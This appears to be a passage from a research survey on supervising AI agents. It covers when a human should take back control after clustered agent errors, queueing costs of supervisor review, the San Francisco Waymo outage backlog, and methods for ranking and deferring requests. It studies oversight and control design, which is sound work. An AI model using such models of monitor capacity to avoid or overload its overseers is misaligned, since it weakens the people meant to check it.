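A timed fallback returns a single decision to the agent. When a supervisor instead takes over a whole job after the agent makes a mistake, someone must decide when the agent can resume. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a project that switches between an agent working alone and a person directing the work with the agent's help. The person is more reliable but costs more, and each switch has a fee.

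Their central assumption is that mistakes come in clusters. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output may then lead to another mistake. They describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events:

current rate of mistakes = normal rate + the fading effects of past mistakes

The project's current state is therefore not enough to decide who should be in control. If two projects look equally healthy but the agent made a mistake in one of them ten minutes ago, it is more likely to make another mistake in that project.

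Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is normally wrong about 1 percent of routine deletions. Just after a mistake, its error rate rises to 9 percent, and the extra 8 percentage points halve every 30 minutes. If the stakes are the same as for the filling disk and the engineer answers at once, the agent should act when its error rate is below 2 percent. The rate falls to that level 90 minutes after the mistake if the agent makes no more mistakes.

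A switch takes effort, because the engineer has to learn what the agent has done and later bring the agent up to date. If she returned control as soon as the error rate fell to 2 percent, one more small problem would make her take it back. She might wait until the rate is 1.5 percent, which takes two hours. In the best solution Yan and colleagues could compute for their model, control likewise switches only if the expected benefit exceeds the switching fee.

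They then used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to train a supervisor in a simulation. The supervisor saw when past mistakes had happened but not the true risk of another one. It was scored on a measure that combined project quality, risk and costs, where higher scores are better. When the agent started in control, the supervisor scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control throughout. A similar supervisor that saw only the number of past mistakes scored −97.2 when the person started in control, which was worse than never handing control back to the agent.

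The best amount of human control depended strongly on how much one mistake raised the risk of others. When the project began with the agent in control, the person had control 46 percent of the time. Halving the effect of past mistakes reduced that share to less than 1 percent, and increasing the effect by half raised the share to 74 percent. A higher penalty for switching control made the trained supervisor more likely to leave control where it started, whether with the person or the agent.

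These results come from a simulation in which, by design, mistakes cluster, careful checking weakens the clusters, and the supervisor learns of every mistake immediately. Yan and colleagues note that late detection would let mistakes accumulate before anyone took over, and that a critical mistake may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include.

### Whether past mistakes predict later ones

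Yan and colleagues looked for clusters in AgentLogs, a collection of records from coding agents on GitHub. In one session, an agent tried to read a file at the wrong location after an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the file containing that step.

They labelled such mistakes in 163 sessions from five software projects. They then fitted one model that used past mistakes to predict later ones and another that used only the project, the type of agent and the time since the session began. On 78 sessions held back for testing, which contained 52 mistakes, the model that used past mistakes predicted the timing of mistakes better. Its log likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model predicts what happened, was 10.0 units higher (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6), which is equivalent to making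 the observed data about 21 percent more likely for each mistake.

The evidence is fairly thin. Only eight of the test sessions contained more than one mistake, and in one of the five projects the predictions were slightly worse with history. In an earlier test with 26 sessions and 20 mistakes, the gain in timing was 1.9, and its 95 percent interval included zero. The researchers chose the larger test after exploring the data, and they call the analysis exploratory and the labels provisional.

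A similar pattern appeared in ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks that give agents conflicting goals. Across 950 runs, agents made 270 decisions with technical failures, such as calling a tool without the information it needed, and 111 of these came after an earlier failure in the same run. Taking past failures into account again improved the predictions, by 4.2 units for every 1,000 decisions, with a 90 percent interval from 1.9 to 7.0. But this is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because a badly formed command is a different kind of mistake from deleting the wrong files.

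Past mistakes may predict later ones without causing them, because a difficult job can produce several mistakes independently. But Yan and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues (2026) that support a causal effect. Adding wrong steps to a model's earlier work made its later steps less accurate, whatever the model's size. The effect was absent in the versions they tested that reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weaker in newer agents.

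When the engineer should return control depends on what is causing the agent's mistakes. If the cause is false information in the agent's working notes, she can correct the notes or start a new session, then return control right away. If the job is too hard for the agent, waiting two hours won't help, and she should keep control until that part is finished. Waiting alone is enough only if the cause goes away by itself, for example when a network fault clears.

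A period without incidents is also weak evidence that the agent is reliable if the engineer has been doing all the work, since the agent has had no chance to make a mistake. She can learn more by letting it propose each step while she makes the decisions. If its proposals for the next 20 deletions match her choices, she has some reason to let it handle routine deletions again, though 20 cases are far too few to show that its error rate is below 2 percent.

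## How a supervisor's workload changes the decision

The calculations so far have used assumed values for the engineer's average response time, 10 minutes in one and 30 in another. In practice, it depends largely on how many requests she receives. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to calculate the wait from the number of requests.

### A queue with one engineer

Suppose the engineer needs five minutes on average to review a request, so she can answer 12 an hour. Requests come from many agents at random, independent moments, and she takes them in the order they arrive. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so some reviews take much longer than others. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue.

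Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each hour and μ the number she can answer. The supervisor load is λ/μ. Over a long period, the queue grows from n requests to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 back to n. Growth happens at rate λ and shrinkage at rate μ, so she must have n + 1 requests for λ/μ times as much of the day as she has n. Averaging over all the possible lengths gives λ/(μ − λ) requests, including the one she is working on. A new request waits for all of these and then for its own review, so the average response time in hours is:

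1/(μ − λ)

At six requests an hour, a new request has one other ahead of it on average, so the answer takes 10 minutes. At ten an hour it has five ahead of it and the answer takes 30 minutes, so a two-thirds increase in load triples the wait. The engineer is still idle for ten minutes of every hour, but she can't save idle minutes from quiet periods for busy ones. At 12 an hour she has no slack, and the queue keeps growing.

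If waiting costs $4 a minute, the expected value of automation is again −$20 for the 10-minute wait and +$60 for the 30-minute wait. The agent should therefore hand over the decision when the supervisor receives six requests an hour and act when the supervisor receives ten, so a change in workload alone can reverse the decision.

### The cost to other requests

The calculation still leaves out x, the harm from delaying other requests. The time the engineer spends on one request also delays every request that arrives after it, until the queue next empties.

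The meta-controller can calculate x from the total time that all requests spend waiting. Six requests that wait 10 minutes each add up to one hour of waiting in every hour, and in general the total is λ/(μ − λ). When λ rises slightly, the total grows by this much for each extra request:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 1/(μ − λ) + λ/(μ − λ)²

The first term on the right is the request's own delay, and the second is the delay it causes for others. At six an hour, both are 10 minutes. A request therefore bears $40 of delay and imposes another $40 on the rest of the queue. With this cost included, the expected value of automation is:

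(p − h)L + c + w + x = −$80 + $20 + $40 + $40 = +$20

Adding x to the calculation means that, at six requests an hour, the agent should now act instead of handing over. The threshold for p is h − (c + w + x)/L, which falls as the load rises. The last column of the table shows how much the company gains each hour by handing these cases to the engineer instead of letting the agents act.

| Requests an hour | Average response | Delay cost (w) | Cost to others (x) | Threshold for p | Gain an hour |
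|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | $24 | $5 | 0.966 | $72 |
| 4 | 7.5 minutes | $30 | $15 | 0.958 | $120 |
| 5.1 | 8.7 minutes | $35 | $25 | 0.95 | $129 |
| 6 | 10 minutes | $40 | $40 | 0.94 | $120 |
| 8 | 15 minutes | $60 | $120 | 0.89 | $0 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | $120 | $600 | 0.62 | −$600 |

As requests become more frequent, the harm to others grows much faster than the harm from delay. At ten requests an hour it is five times as large, and an agent that is wrong in a third of cases should still act alone. An error threshold that high is a sign that too many requests are already reaching the engineer.

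### Agents that count only their own delay

Suppose 12 cases like the filling disk come up every hour across the company's servers, and the agents can't see how long the queue is. Before any delay, a review is still worth $60. If each meta-controller counts its own delay but leaves out x, the agents will keep asking until the average wait costs $60, which happens at eight requests an hour. At that rate, the cost of waiting cancels out the value of the reviews, so the company does no better than if the agents never asked.

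The best rate is about 5.1 requests an hour, which is worth about $129 an hour. Edelson and Hildebrand (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, studied this kind of queue, where customers decide whether to join without seeing how many others are waiting. Hassin and Haviv (2003), in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, give the formulas. If R is the value of a review before delay and C is the cost of an hour's wait, the two rates are:

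rate when each counts only its own delay = μ − C/R = 12 − 240/60 = 8

best rate = μ − √(Cμ/R) = 12 − √48 ≈ 5.1

A fee on each request can close the gap. The right fee equals the cost that one more request imposes on the others at the best rate, here about $25. Software agents don't have to pay real money, because the meta-controller can add $25 to the cost of asking. At 5.1 requests an hour, asking and acting are then equally good, so the agents should hand over about 42 percent of the 12 cases, chosen at random. If they all made the same choice, the engineer would be either overloaded or idle.

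This result assumes that the cases are identical and arrive at random, and that there are more of them than the engineer should answer. If only four came up each hour, the agents should hand over all of them, since the value of automation at that rate is −$15. If the stakes differed between cases, choosing at random would waste her time on the least valuable requests.

An agent that can see the queue does much better than one that can't. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, analysed customers who count the people ahead of them before joining. Each request ahead of the agent's own adds five minutes, or $20, to its expected wait. An agent that counts only its own delay will join behind two other requests, where it breaks even, but not behind three. With 12 cases an hour, the company gains $180 an hour if agents follow this rule. It gains $240 if they ask only when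 the engineer is free, and the same if they ask only when she has at most one request. That is almost twice the $129 available when the queue is hidden, because agents who can see the queue can avoid asking when the wait would be long.

Naor points out that the self-interested limit doesn't depend on how many requests are likely to come next, so it can't always be best for everyone. He also warns against letting whoever collects a toll set its size. If the on-call team billed other departments for each request and tried to maximise its income, it would often charge too much and leave the engineer underused.

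AI has revived the idea of charging for attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a price on human review in patent offices, courts and academic journals, where AI lets people produce submissions faster than anyone can check them. Outsiders decide what to submit there, so the price has to be one they will notice. A company that runs its own agents can directly set the rule for when they ask for human review.

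### Long reviews, repairs and a second engineer

The average length of a review is not enough to predict the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that also includes how much the lengths vary. If v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average, the average wait before a review begins is:

load/(1 − load) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

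For exponential review times, v is 1. At six requests an hour, the wait is then five minutes and the review takes another five, as before. If every review took exactly five minutes, v would be 0 and the response time would fall to 7.5 minutes. If instead nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average review still takes five minutes, but the average response takes 15.6 minutes and costs $62. Handing over then loses money even before counting the cost to others, because an occasional long review delays every request behind it.

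Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on mistakes that pass a quick check and later return as extra work for the same team. In their model, an AI tool can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue, because a few failures take so long to correct. The tool can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its work and fixing the mistakes missed by the check take less human time than doing the job by hand.

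The same accounting can reverse the advice to act when the engineer is busy. The agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, so if she has to repair every broken backup herself and each one takes three hours, an unreviewed deletion takes an average of nine minutes of her time. A reviewed deletion takes 6.8 minutes, five for the review and 1.8 for repairing her own occasional mistakes. Letting the agents act would then add to her workload, so a meta-controller should count the repairs that reach the supervisor as well as the requests.

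A company can also relieve a crowded queue by adding a second engineer. Besanson models human review as a single queue served by several people, in which a request waits only if all of them are busy. With two engineers in the example, the agents could hand over all 12 cases an hour and get an answer in under seven minutes on average. That gains $400 an hour, about three times what one engineer can gain with a hidden queue, provided both engineers have other useful work to do between requests. Besanson concludes that a company must choose its rule for handing over and its staffing together. A company may not notice that telling its agents to be more cautious also makes its engineers slower to answer.

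### A threshold that follows the backlog

The methods for learning to defer described earlier typically applied a fixed penalty to each case sent to a person. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that the penalty should not be fixed when the team's size is, because each request delays those behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, similarly object that social media platforms send posts to human moderators above a fixed score, even though the flow of posts and the moderators' capacity vary over time.

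Wang and Rachev describe the state of the system with two quantities: q, the number of tasks that human experts are reviewing or have yet to start, and θ, the automated system's current reliability. Reliability switches at random between a normal condition and one or more worse ones, for example because the data have changed since the system was trained. Each new task arrives with a risk score s, and the controller either automates it or hands it to the experts.

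Automating the task has an expected cost of c_auto(s, θ), which rises with the risk score and is at least as high when the system is less reliable. Handing it over costs a fee, c_h, and makes the backlog longer by one. If V(q, θ) is the expected total of all future costs under the best policy, with later costs discounted, the controller should hand over when:

c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)

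Wang and Rachev call the difference between the two values of V the shadow price of capacity. It covers the delay to this task and to all the others, so it corresponds to w + x, while the fee corresponds to c and the left-hand side to (1 − p)L. The model has no term for the engineer's mistakes, because its experts are always right, however long their queue. If people judge less well when they have more to review, a long backlog is a stronger reason to act than it is in the model.

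The threshold in the paper is a risk score, and the controller hands over tasks that score above it. Raising this threshold therefore leads to fewer requests, as lowering the threshold for p does. The equation implies that such a threshold exists, because riskier tasks cost more to automate and the right-hand side is the same for all tasks.

Wang and Rachev also prove that the risk threshold never falls as the backlog grows. Each extra task in the queue adds at least as large a penalty as the one before, so the next request must be at least as risky to justify its place. One step of their proof is loose because it assumes that the lower of two convex curves is convex, which isn't true in general. But the result agrees with older work on controlling admission to queues. In the example with the visible queue, the agents likewise stop asking once enough requests are waiting.

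Falling reliability has a less certain effect, because it gives an agent reasons both to hand over and to act. The same score now means a greater risk, which favours handing over. But other tasks have become riskier too, so the experts will receive more requests and their time is more valuable, which favours acting. Suppose a change in the backup software doubles the agents' error rate without changing the confidence they report, so that a reported 0.96 now means a true accuracy of 0.92. With six requests an hour, an agent needs a true accuracy of 0.94 to act, so it now has to report 0.97 instead of 0.94. If the extra caution raises the load to seven an hour, the required report falls to 0.96, which is still stricter than before the change. At nine an hour it falls to 0.91, so an agent should act on a lower reported confidence than it needed before the change.

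Wang and Rachev prove that the risk threshold falls or stays the same if the extra cost of automation is always at least as large as the increase in the shadow price. This condition is hard to check because the shadow price is known only after solving the whole model. Their simulation probably doesn't meet it, because lower reliability adds almost nothing to the cost of tasks with scores near zero, so the condition would require that the shadow price never rise. The threshold still fell in the simulation, which suggests that the effect is more common than the proof guarantees.

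The simulation is weak evidence about how much a changing threshold helps. Ten tasks a minute arrived at a system with five experts, each of whom could answer 1.2 a minute. The reported average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that changed with the backlog, and 26.1 with one that changed with both backlog and reliability. But the fixed threshold sent less than 3 percent of tasks to the experts, so they were idle most of the time. If these costs are per minute, as they appear to be, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would have sent the experts 42 percent of tasks, well within their capacity, and cost about 23, less than the policy the paper calls optimal. The case for following the backlog therefore rests on the proof and on older queueing theory, not on the reported 55 percent reduction in cost.

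### When no threshold is enough

A controller can always shorten the queue by automating more tasks, but a company may limit how much risk it will accept. Wang and Rachev add such a limit, a ceiling on the expected loss from errors in automated tasks. For each level of reliability, the ceiling determines the highest score a task can have and still be automated. Tasks with higher scores must go to a person, and the average amount of this work over time is the minimum load on the experts.

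They prove that if the minimum load is below the experts' capacity, some policy satisfies the safety rule and keeps the average queue finite. If the minimum load is above capacity, then under any policy either the queue grows without limit or the controller automates tasks that the rule forbids. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, so the company has to hire more experts or accept fewer tasks.

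Suppose the company's agents propose 100 actions an hour, and its safety rule sends the engineer eight of them in normal conditions and 40 when the agents are unreliable. She can answer 12 an hour. If the agents are unreliable 10 percent of the time, she receives an average of 11.2 an hour and the queue is stable. At 15 percent, the average is 12.8 and her backlog keeps growing.

A stable queue can still be far too slow. In the first case, a two-hour spell of unreliable behaviour leaves the engineer with 56 more requests than she can answer. Once the agents are back to normal, she clears the backlog at only four requests an hour, which takes 14 hours. The queue still counts as manageable under the theorem, but 14 hours is too long to leave a database whose disk is filling up. A company should also test its staffing against the worst few hours it expects.

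### Surges

The formulas for the single engineer assume that requests arrive independently. When one outside change affects many agents, they may all send requests at once. If the engineer's six requests an hour came in bursts of six, with one burst an hour on average, her average response time would rise from 10 minutes to 35. A meta-controller that used only the average load would still predict 10 minutes, because that load would be the same.

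Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study bursts of demand at a remote support centre for driverless cars. Each burst comes from a single car that needs help and sends out many simulated versions of what might happen next, which several people answer at once. Their approach to staffing also suits bursts with a shared cause. They choose the number of staff from the probability that demand exceeds capacity, which depends on the size of the bursts as well as average demand.

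On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

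In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

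The backlog may not explain every stalled car. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so we can't tell how far demand exceeded capacity. But the company's own account shows that one event that affects many cars at once can overwhelm human support just when delay is most harmful.

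Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked in smaller outages. A rule that suits a small fleet can fail in a larger one because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the fleet. Stalled cars also block one another, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so a delay to one car can delay others. A person who helps each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

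The company's main remedy is to give all its cars information about power outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This raises p before any car has to ask for help. It is a sensible response to a surge because hundreds of cars would otherwise send in the same question separately. However, an error in that information would also reach every car.

The server agents could face the same problem if a faulty update filled the disks of 30 servers at once. If all 30 asked the engineer, the last would wait two and a half hours. The delays would cost $9,300 in total, while the reviews would be worth only $1,800 even without any delay. After subtracting the cost of its wait, the first request is worth $40, the second $20 and the third nothing. No more than two agents should ask, and the rest should act.

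A combined request is much better. If the 30 proposals all rest on the belief that the backup server no longer needs these logs, they are probably all right or all wrong, and the engineer could settle them in five minutes by answering one question about the backup server. She is four percentage points more accurate than the agents and a shared mistake would cost $60,000, so her answer prevents $2,400 of losses on average. Her time costs $20 and the delay to 30 servers costs $600, leaving an average gain of $1,780. If she is wrong, the mistake would affect all 30 servers, so the company should first apply her answer to one server if it can check the result quickly.

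The meta-controllers have to share information to combine requests. If 30 of them check the queue in the same second, each finds the engineer free and sends a request. A shared counter prevents this if it registers each request before the next meta-controller checks. It can also compare the reasons for the requests and hold back those that a pending answer is likely to settle.

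## Choosing which requests a shared supervisor answers

Even after the meta-controllers combine duplicate questions, the engineer may have more requests than she can answer. Suppose she has time for one review before a meeting and three agents request it. One is working on the disk that is filling up, and another on the undocumented vendor's log files from an earlier example. The third has proposed changing a firewall rule, and a mistake would cut customers off from the company's website and cost $10,000. The figures are again invented.

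| Proposed action | p | h | L | Agent's expected loss | Gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the vendor's log files | 0.70 | 0.70 | $2,000 | $600 | −$20 |
| Delete the old log files on the full disk | 0.95 | 0.99 | $2,000 | $100 | +$60 |
| Change the firewall rule | 0.98 | 0.995 | $10,000 | $200 | +$130 |

Ignoring delay, the gain from a review is (h − p)L − c. The firewall rule is the most valuable request to review, even though the agent is surest about it. A meta-controller that sends the engineer the request the agent is least sure about would pick the vendor's files instead, and the company would lose $20 because she knows no more about them than the agent does. Ranking requests by the agent's expected loss would also pick the vendor's files.

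For a batch of cases that arrive together, ranking by this gain is the best rule, as Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) prove in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. They also assume that a person becomes less accurate as she receives more cases. For each possible number of cases n, their method calculates:

gain from referring a case = machine's expected cost − person's expected cost when she has n cases

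For each n, the method adds up the gains from the n cases with the largest gains, then chooses the n with the largest total. Ranking cases by gain works because the total loss equals the loss if the machine decided every case, minus the gains on the cases it refers.

Suppose the engineer could fit in two reviews, but hurrying would lower her accuracy on each by one percentage point. The firewall review would then gain $30 and the disk review $40, or $70 in total. Sending her the firewall rule alone gains $130, so adding the second request would reduce the gain by $60. The disk review would also now rank above the firewall review, which is why the method ranks the cases again for each n.

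Kaza and colleagues tested the method with people who had two minutes to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. The method chose which objects they saw in half of the rounds, and the computer chose at random in the other half. Among the 14 participants whose data the researchers kept, results were clearly better when the method chose. In simulations, a version that always referred the same number of cases did almost as well as one that varied the number, so a company could keep the engineer's workload steady with little loss in performance.

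But the experiment is little evidence about how the method compares with ranking by uncertainty, because it used random choice as the comparison, which is much easier to beat. The model also assumes that the person's rates of false alarms and missed threats don't vary from object to object. Her advantage is then greatest where the machine's choice between labels is closest, so the two rankings would probably have agreed on most objects.

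Raghu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which eye photographs an algorithm should assess and which should go to doctors. Ranking the photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone worked better than giving them all to the doctors or all to the algorithm. Ranking them by the predicted difference between the doctors' error and the algorithm's worked better still. The algorithm could take 44 percent of the photographs without making a mistake under this ranking, compared with 35 percent under the uncertainty ranking. Ranking by the actual difference, which nobody would know in practice, brought a larger improvement. Better estimates of who will be right could therefore help more than a slightly more accurate algorithm.

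### Searching, working and asking

An agent that needs to know whether the backup server reads the old logs could check the configuration records, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. A batch ranking assumes that the agent can only act or wait for a decision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one supervisor and can also look for the answer themselves or do other work.

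In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. It can also send a question, which stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The person is available in some periods, at random, and answers at most one question in each. These agents ask for information and don't hand over the decision, but both kinds of request take up the person's attention.

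An agent doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let r be the probability that they do, and s the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

rs(1 − s)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − s)^k)

The numerator is the chance that the answer is there, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches all fail. If r is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21, 14, 8, 4 and then 2 percent.

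One of Wang and colleagues' examples uses these probabilities and assigns a penalty of 1 to each period of delay, 1 to the person's time spent answering and 0.1 to each search. The person is available half of the time. An agent that finds the answer to an open question itself avoids an average penalty of 3 (2 for waiting and 1 for her time). It should therefore keep searching until its chance of success falls below one in 30, which happens after five failures. The best time to ask depends on the penalty for interrupting her. If it is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

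An agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose that an interruption counts as a loss of 1, that there is a 50% chance the records contain the answer, and that a single search will show whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do has an expected loss of 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks first, so it should search. With one period of other work left, the expected loss is 3.6 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks first, so it should ask. It can work while the person answers, but a search would take time it needs for that work.

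The result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If sending a question ended the search, as it does in some agent interfaces, asking first would cost 4 and the agent should search first. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, the option to withdraw lowered the total cost in every setting they examined, but in 19 to 40 percent of settings it also increased the number of questions the person answered. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore favour a worse design.

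In the example, however, asking early saves the agent only 0.05 and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. If other agents are waiting for her, the delay to them could easily outweigh that saving.

### Why a score for each request is not enough

One way to share a supervisor's time is to score each question and answer the highest-scoring ones first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task is always best, even if it accounts for how often the supervisor is available.

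In the paper's example, the person is always available, and three tasks can do no more work until their questions are answered. Task A loses 4 for every period of delay, and a search has a 75 percent chance of finding its answer. Task B loses 1 per period, and a search has a 10 percent chance. Task C loses 0.5 per period, and only the person can answer its question.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A while B searches. B will probably still need her afterwards, but delaying it does little harm. Answering B first would be slightly worse, because it would leave the urgent task waiting a quarter of the time.

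When C joins them, the person should answer B first. If she answers A first, there is a 90 percent chance that B's search fails and C has to wait behind it, compared with a 25 percent chance that A's search fails and delays C if she answers B first. Adding C reverses the order of A and B without changing either task, so a score computed for each task separately can't give the right order both with and without C. The gain from a review, which was used to rank the firewall rule first, is such a score. It works when the engineer receives all her cases at once, but not when agents may solve their own problems while others wait.

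### The pairwise policy

In principle, a computer could work out the best plan for all the tasks together, but the number of possible situations multiplies with each task. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves only problems with one or two tasks and combines the results. For each pair of tasks, it calculates:

price of sharing = cost when both tasks share one person − cost when each has its own

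Suppose two tasks both need the supervisor, have no other work, and lose 4 and 1 per period. If she is available half of the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her adds a loss of 2. The policy estimates the whole group's future loss by adding what each task would lose alone to the extra loss for every pair. In every period, it compares possible plans and chooses the one with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss. A question that would delay several other tasks raises this sum, so its agent is more likely to search instead.

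This policy is optimal when at most two tasks still need an answer. Once no search can succeed, it is within a factor of two of optimal for any number of tasks. Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee for when searches are still useful, which is the case the policy is mainly for. They can check a bound for a particular group, but the check takes about as much computing as finding the optimal plan.

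The policy's measured results are much better than its guarantees. On 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, it was 0.07 percent worse than the optimum on average and 1.87 percent worse at most. The table shows how much better it did on average than three simpler rules and a version of the same planner that ignores the penalties for sharing.

| Alternative | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
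|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18% |
| Always ask, in random order | 31% |
| Work until stuck, search once, then ask | 29% |
| Same planner without the prices of sharing | 1.1% |

So in small groups, most of the benefit comes from planning when to search, work and ask, and very little comes from accounting for the effect on other tasks. Accounting for that effect matters more in larger groups. In simulations with 48 tasks, it saved 12 percent, and a decision took about 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

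Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out groups of four purchasing tasks. For each purchase, the model had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time, but its instructions omitted the deadline. A search returned six documents, which might include the right deadline among outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script stood in for the human supervisor and always gave the correct answer.

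The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though in one it tied with two other policies. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, its average cost was 11 percent lower than that of the planner that ignored the prices of sharing. That planner never searched, because an expensive search wasn't worth it for the agent alone. With only ten groups in each setting, this saving varied widely, but the underlying model predicted a similar saving of 9 percent. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, both planners asked every question, so the saving was zero.

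The language model made no mistakes in any of these tasks, so the study tests coordination but not what happens when an agent misreads a document. The theory also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. It leaves out the option of acting on a best guess, which the server agent takes when it deletes the files without asking. Adding that option would require p and L, and agents following the best policy might then ask much less often.

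The policy also requires estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. Moderate errors in these estimates raised the policy's average distance from the optimum from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent, but the worst group lost 10 percent. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the planner without prices did better. The model allows one answer per period and treats each period as independent, but people tend to answer several questions in one sitting. A company whose engineer checks her messages twice a day would need a different model.

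### Learning who should decide

Ranking by the gain from a review requires estimates of p and h for each kind of case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning such estimates from past decisions. Earlier methods for teams usually assumed that every expert had judged every past case, which few companies could arrange. This method needs only one expert's decision on each case, because it trains a single model to predict how likely each team member is to be right.

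Their system then assigns cases in batches, with a limit on how many each person can take. Suppose two engineers can take one case each. Ana gets database cases right 99 percent of the time and network cases 98 percent, while Ben's figures are 97 and 80 percent. If a database case arrives first and goes to Ana, the network case that follows goes to Ben, who gets one in five wrong. Giving Ben the database case and Ana the network case reduces the expected number of mistakes from 0.21 to 0.05.

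Alves and colleagues tested the system on suspicious applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It lowered the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. They trained the classifier on all cases, including those that analysts would probably handle, because a classifier that specialises in its own share, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method, might do badly when analysts are away and it has to take their cases.

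The training data came from a period when analysts received suspicious applications at random, so each analyst had seen the full range. By contrast, a company that has always sent its database cases to Ana can't learn from its records how well Ben would handle them.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a method that learns how accurate each decider is while the system is running. It assumes a company has fixed the share of cases each decider should receive, such as 10 percent for people and 90 percent for a model. If both accuracies were known, the best policy would give people the tenth of cases where h − p, their accuracy minus the model's, is largest. With more deciders, it would subtract a penalty from each one's accuracy on a case and choose the decider with the highest result. The penalty is larger for deciders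 whose time is in greater demand.

Because nobody knows the prices in advance, Wu and colleagues keep a running count for each decider. The count rises when the decider gets more than its share of cases and falls, though never below zero, when it gets less. Each case goes to the decider with the highest value of:

estimated accuracy − η × running count

The constant η controls how strictly the method enforces the shares, and it has to suit the size of the accuracy differences. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 in their main tests. With a 10 percent share for the engineer, each case that goes to the agent then typically shifts the comparison by ten percentage points in her favour. If she is only about four points more accurate than the agent, these shifts outweigh the differences between cases, and she gets roughly every tenth case regardless of how much she would improve accuracy on it. A smaller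 η would respond better to those differences but let the shares drift further from their targets.

In tests with classifiers, language models and a human annotator, the method consistently made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Choosing the decider with the best current score worked about as well as deliberately trying uncertain options. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the fixed shares keep sending cases to every decider, so the method keeps learning about all of them. But they assume that the correct answer becomes known right after each decision, even when no person has looked at the case. The method also maximises accuracy without regard to stakes, so a company would have to weight each case by L.

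### Learning only from finished reviews

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must wait for a person to review a language model's answer before it learns whether the answer was correct. The system learns nothing from answers accepted without review, and a long queue delays what it learns from the rest.

A meta-controller that relies on the average result so far can get stuck with a wrong estimate of an agent's accuracy, p. An agent with an accuracy of 0.95 has a 60 percent chance of getting its first ten reviewed deletions right. If it does, the meta-controller would estimate p as 1 and stop requesting reviews, so no further reviews could correct the estimate.

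Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for each level of the model's confidence. Roughly, they take the lowest accuracy that the completed reviews don't rule out. After n reviews without a mistake, the estimate is:

(T log T)^(−1/n)

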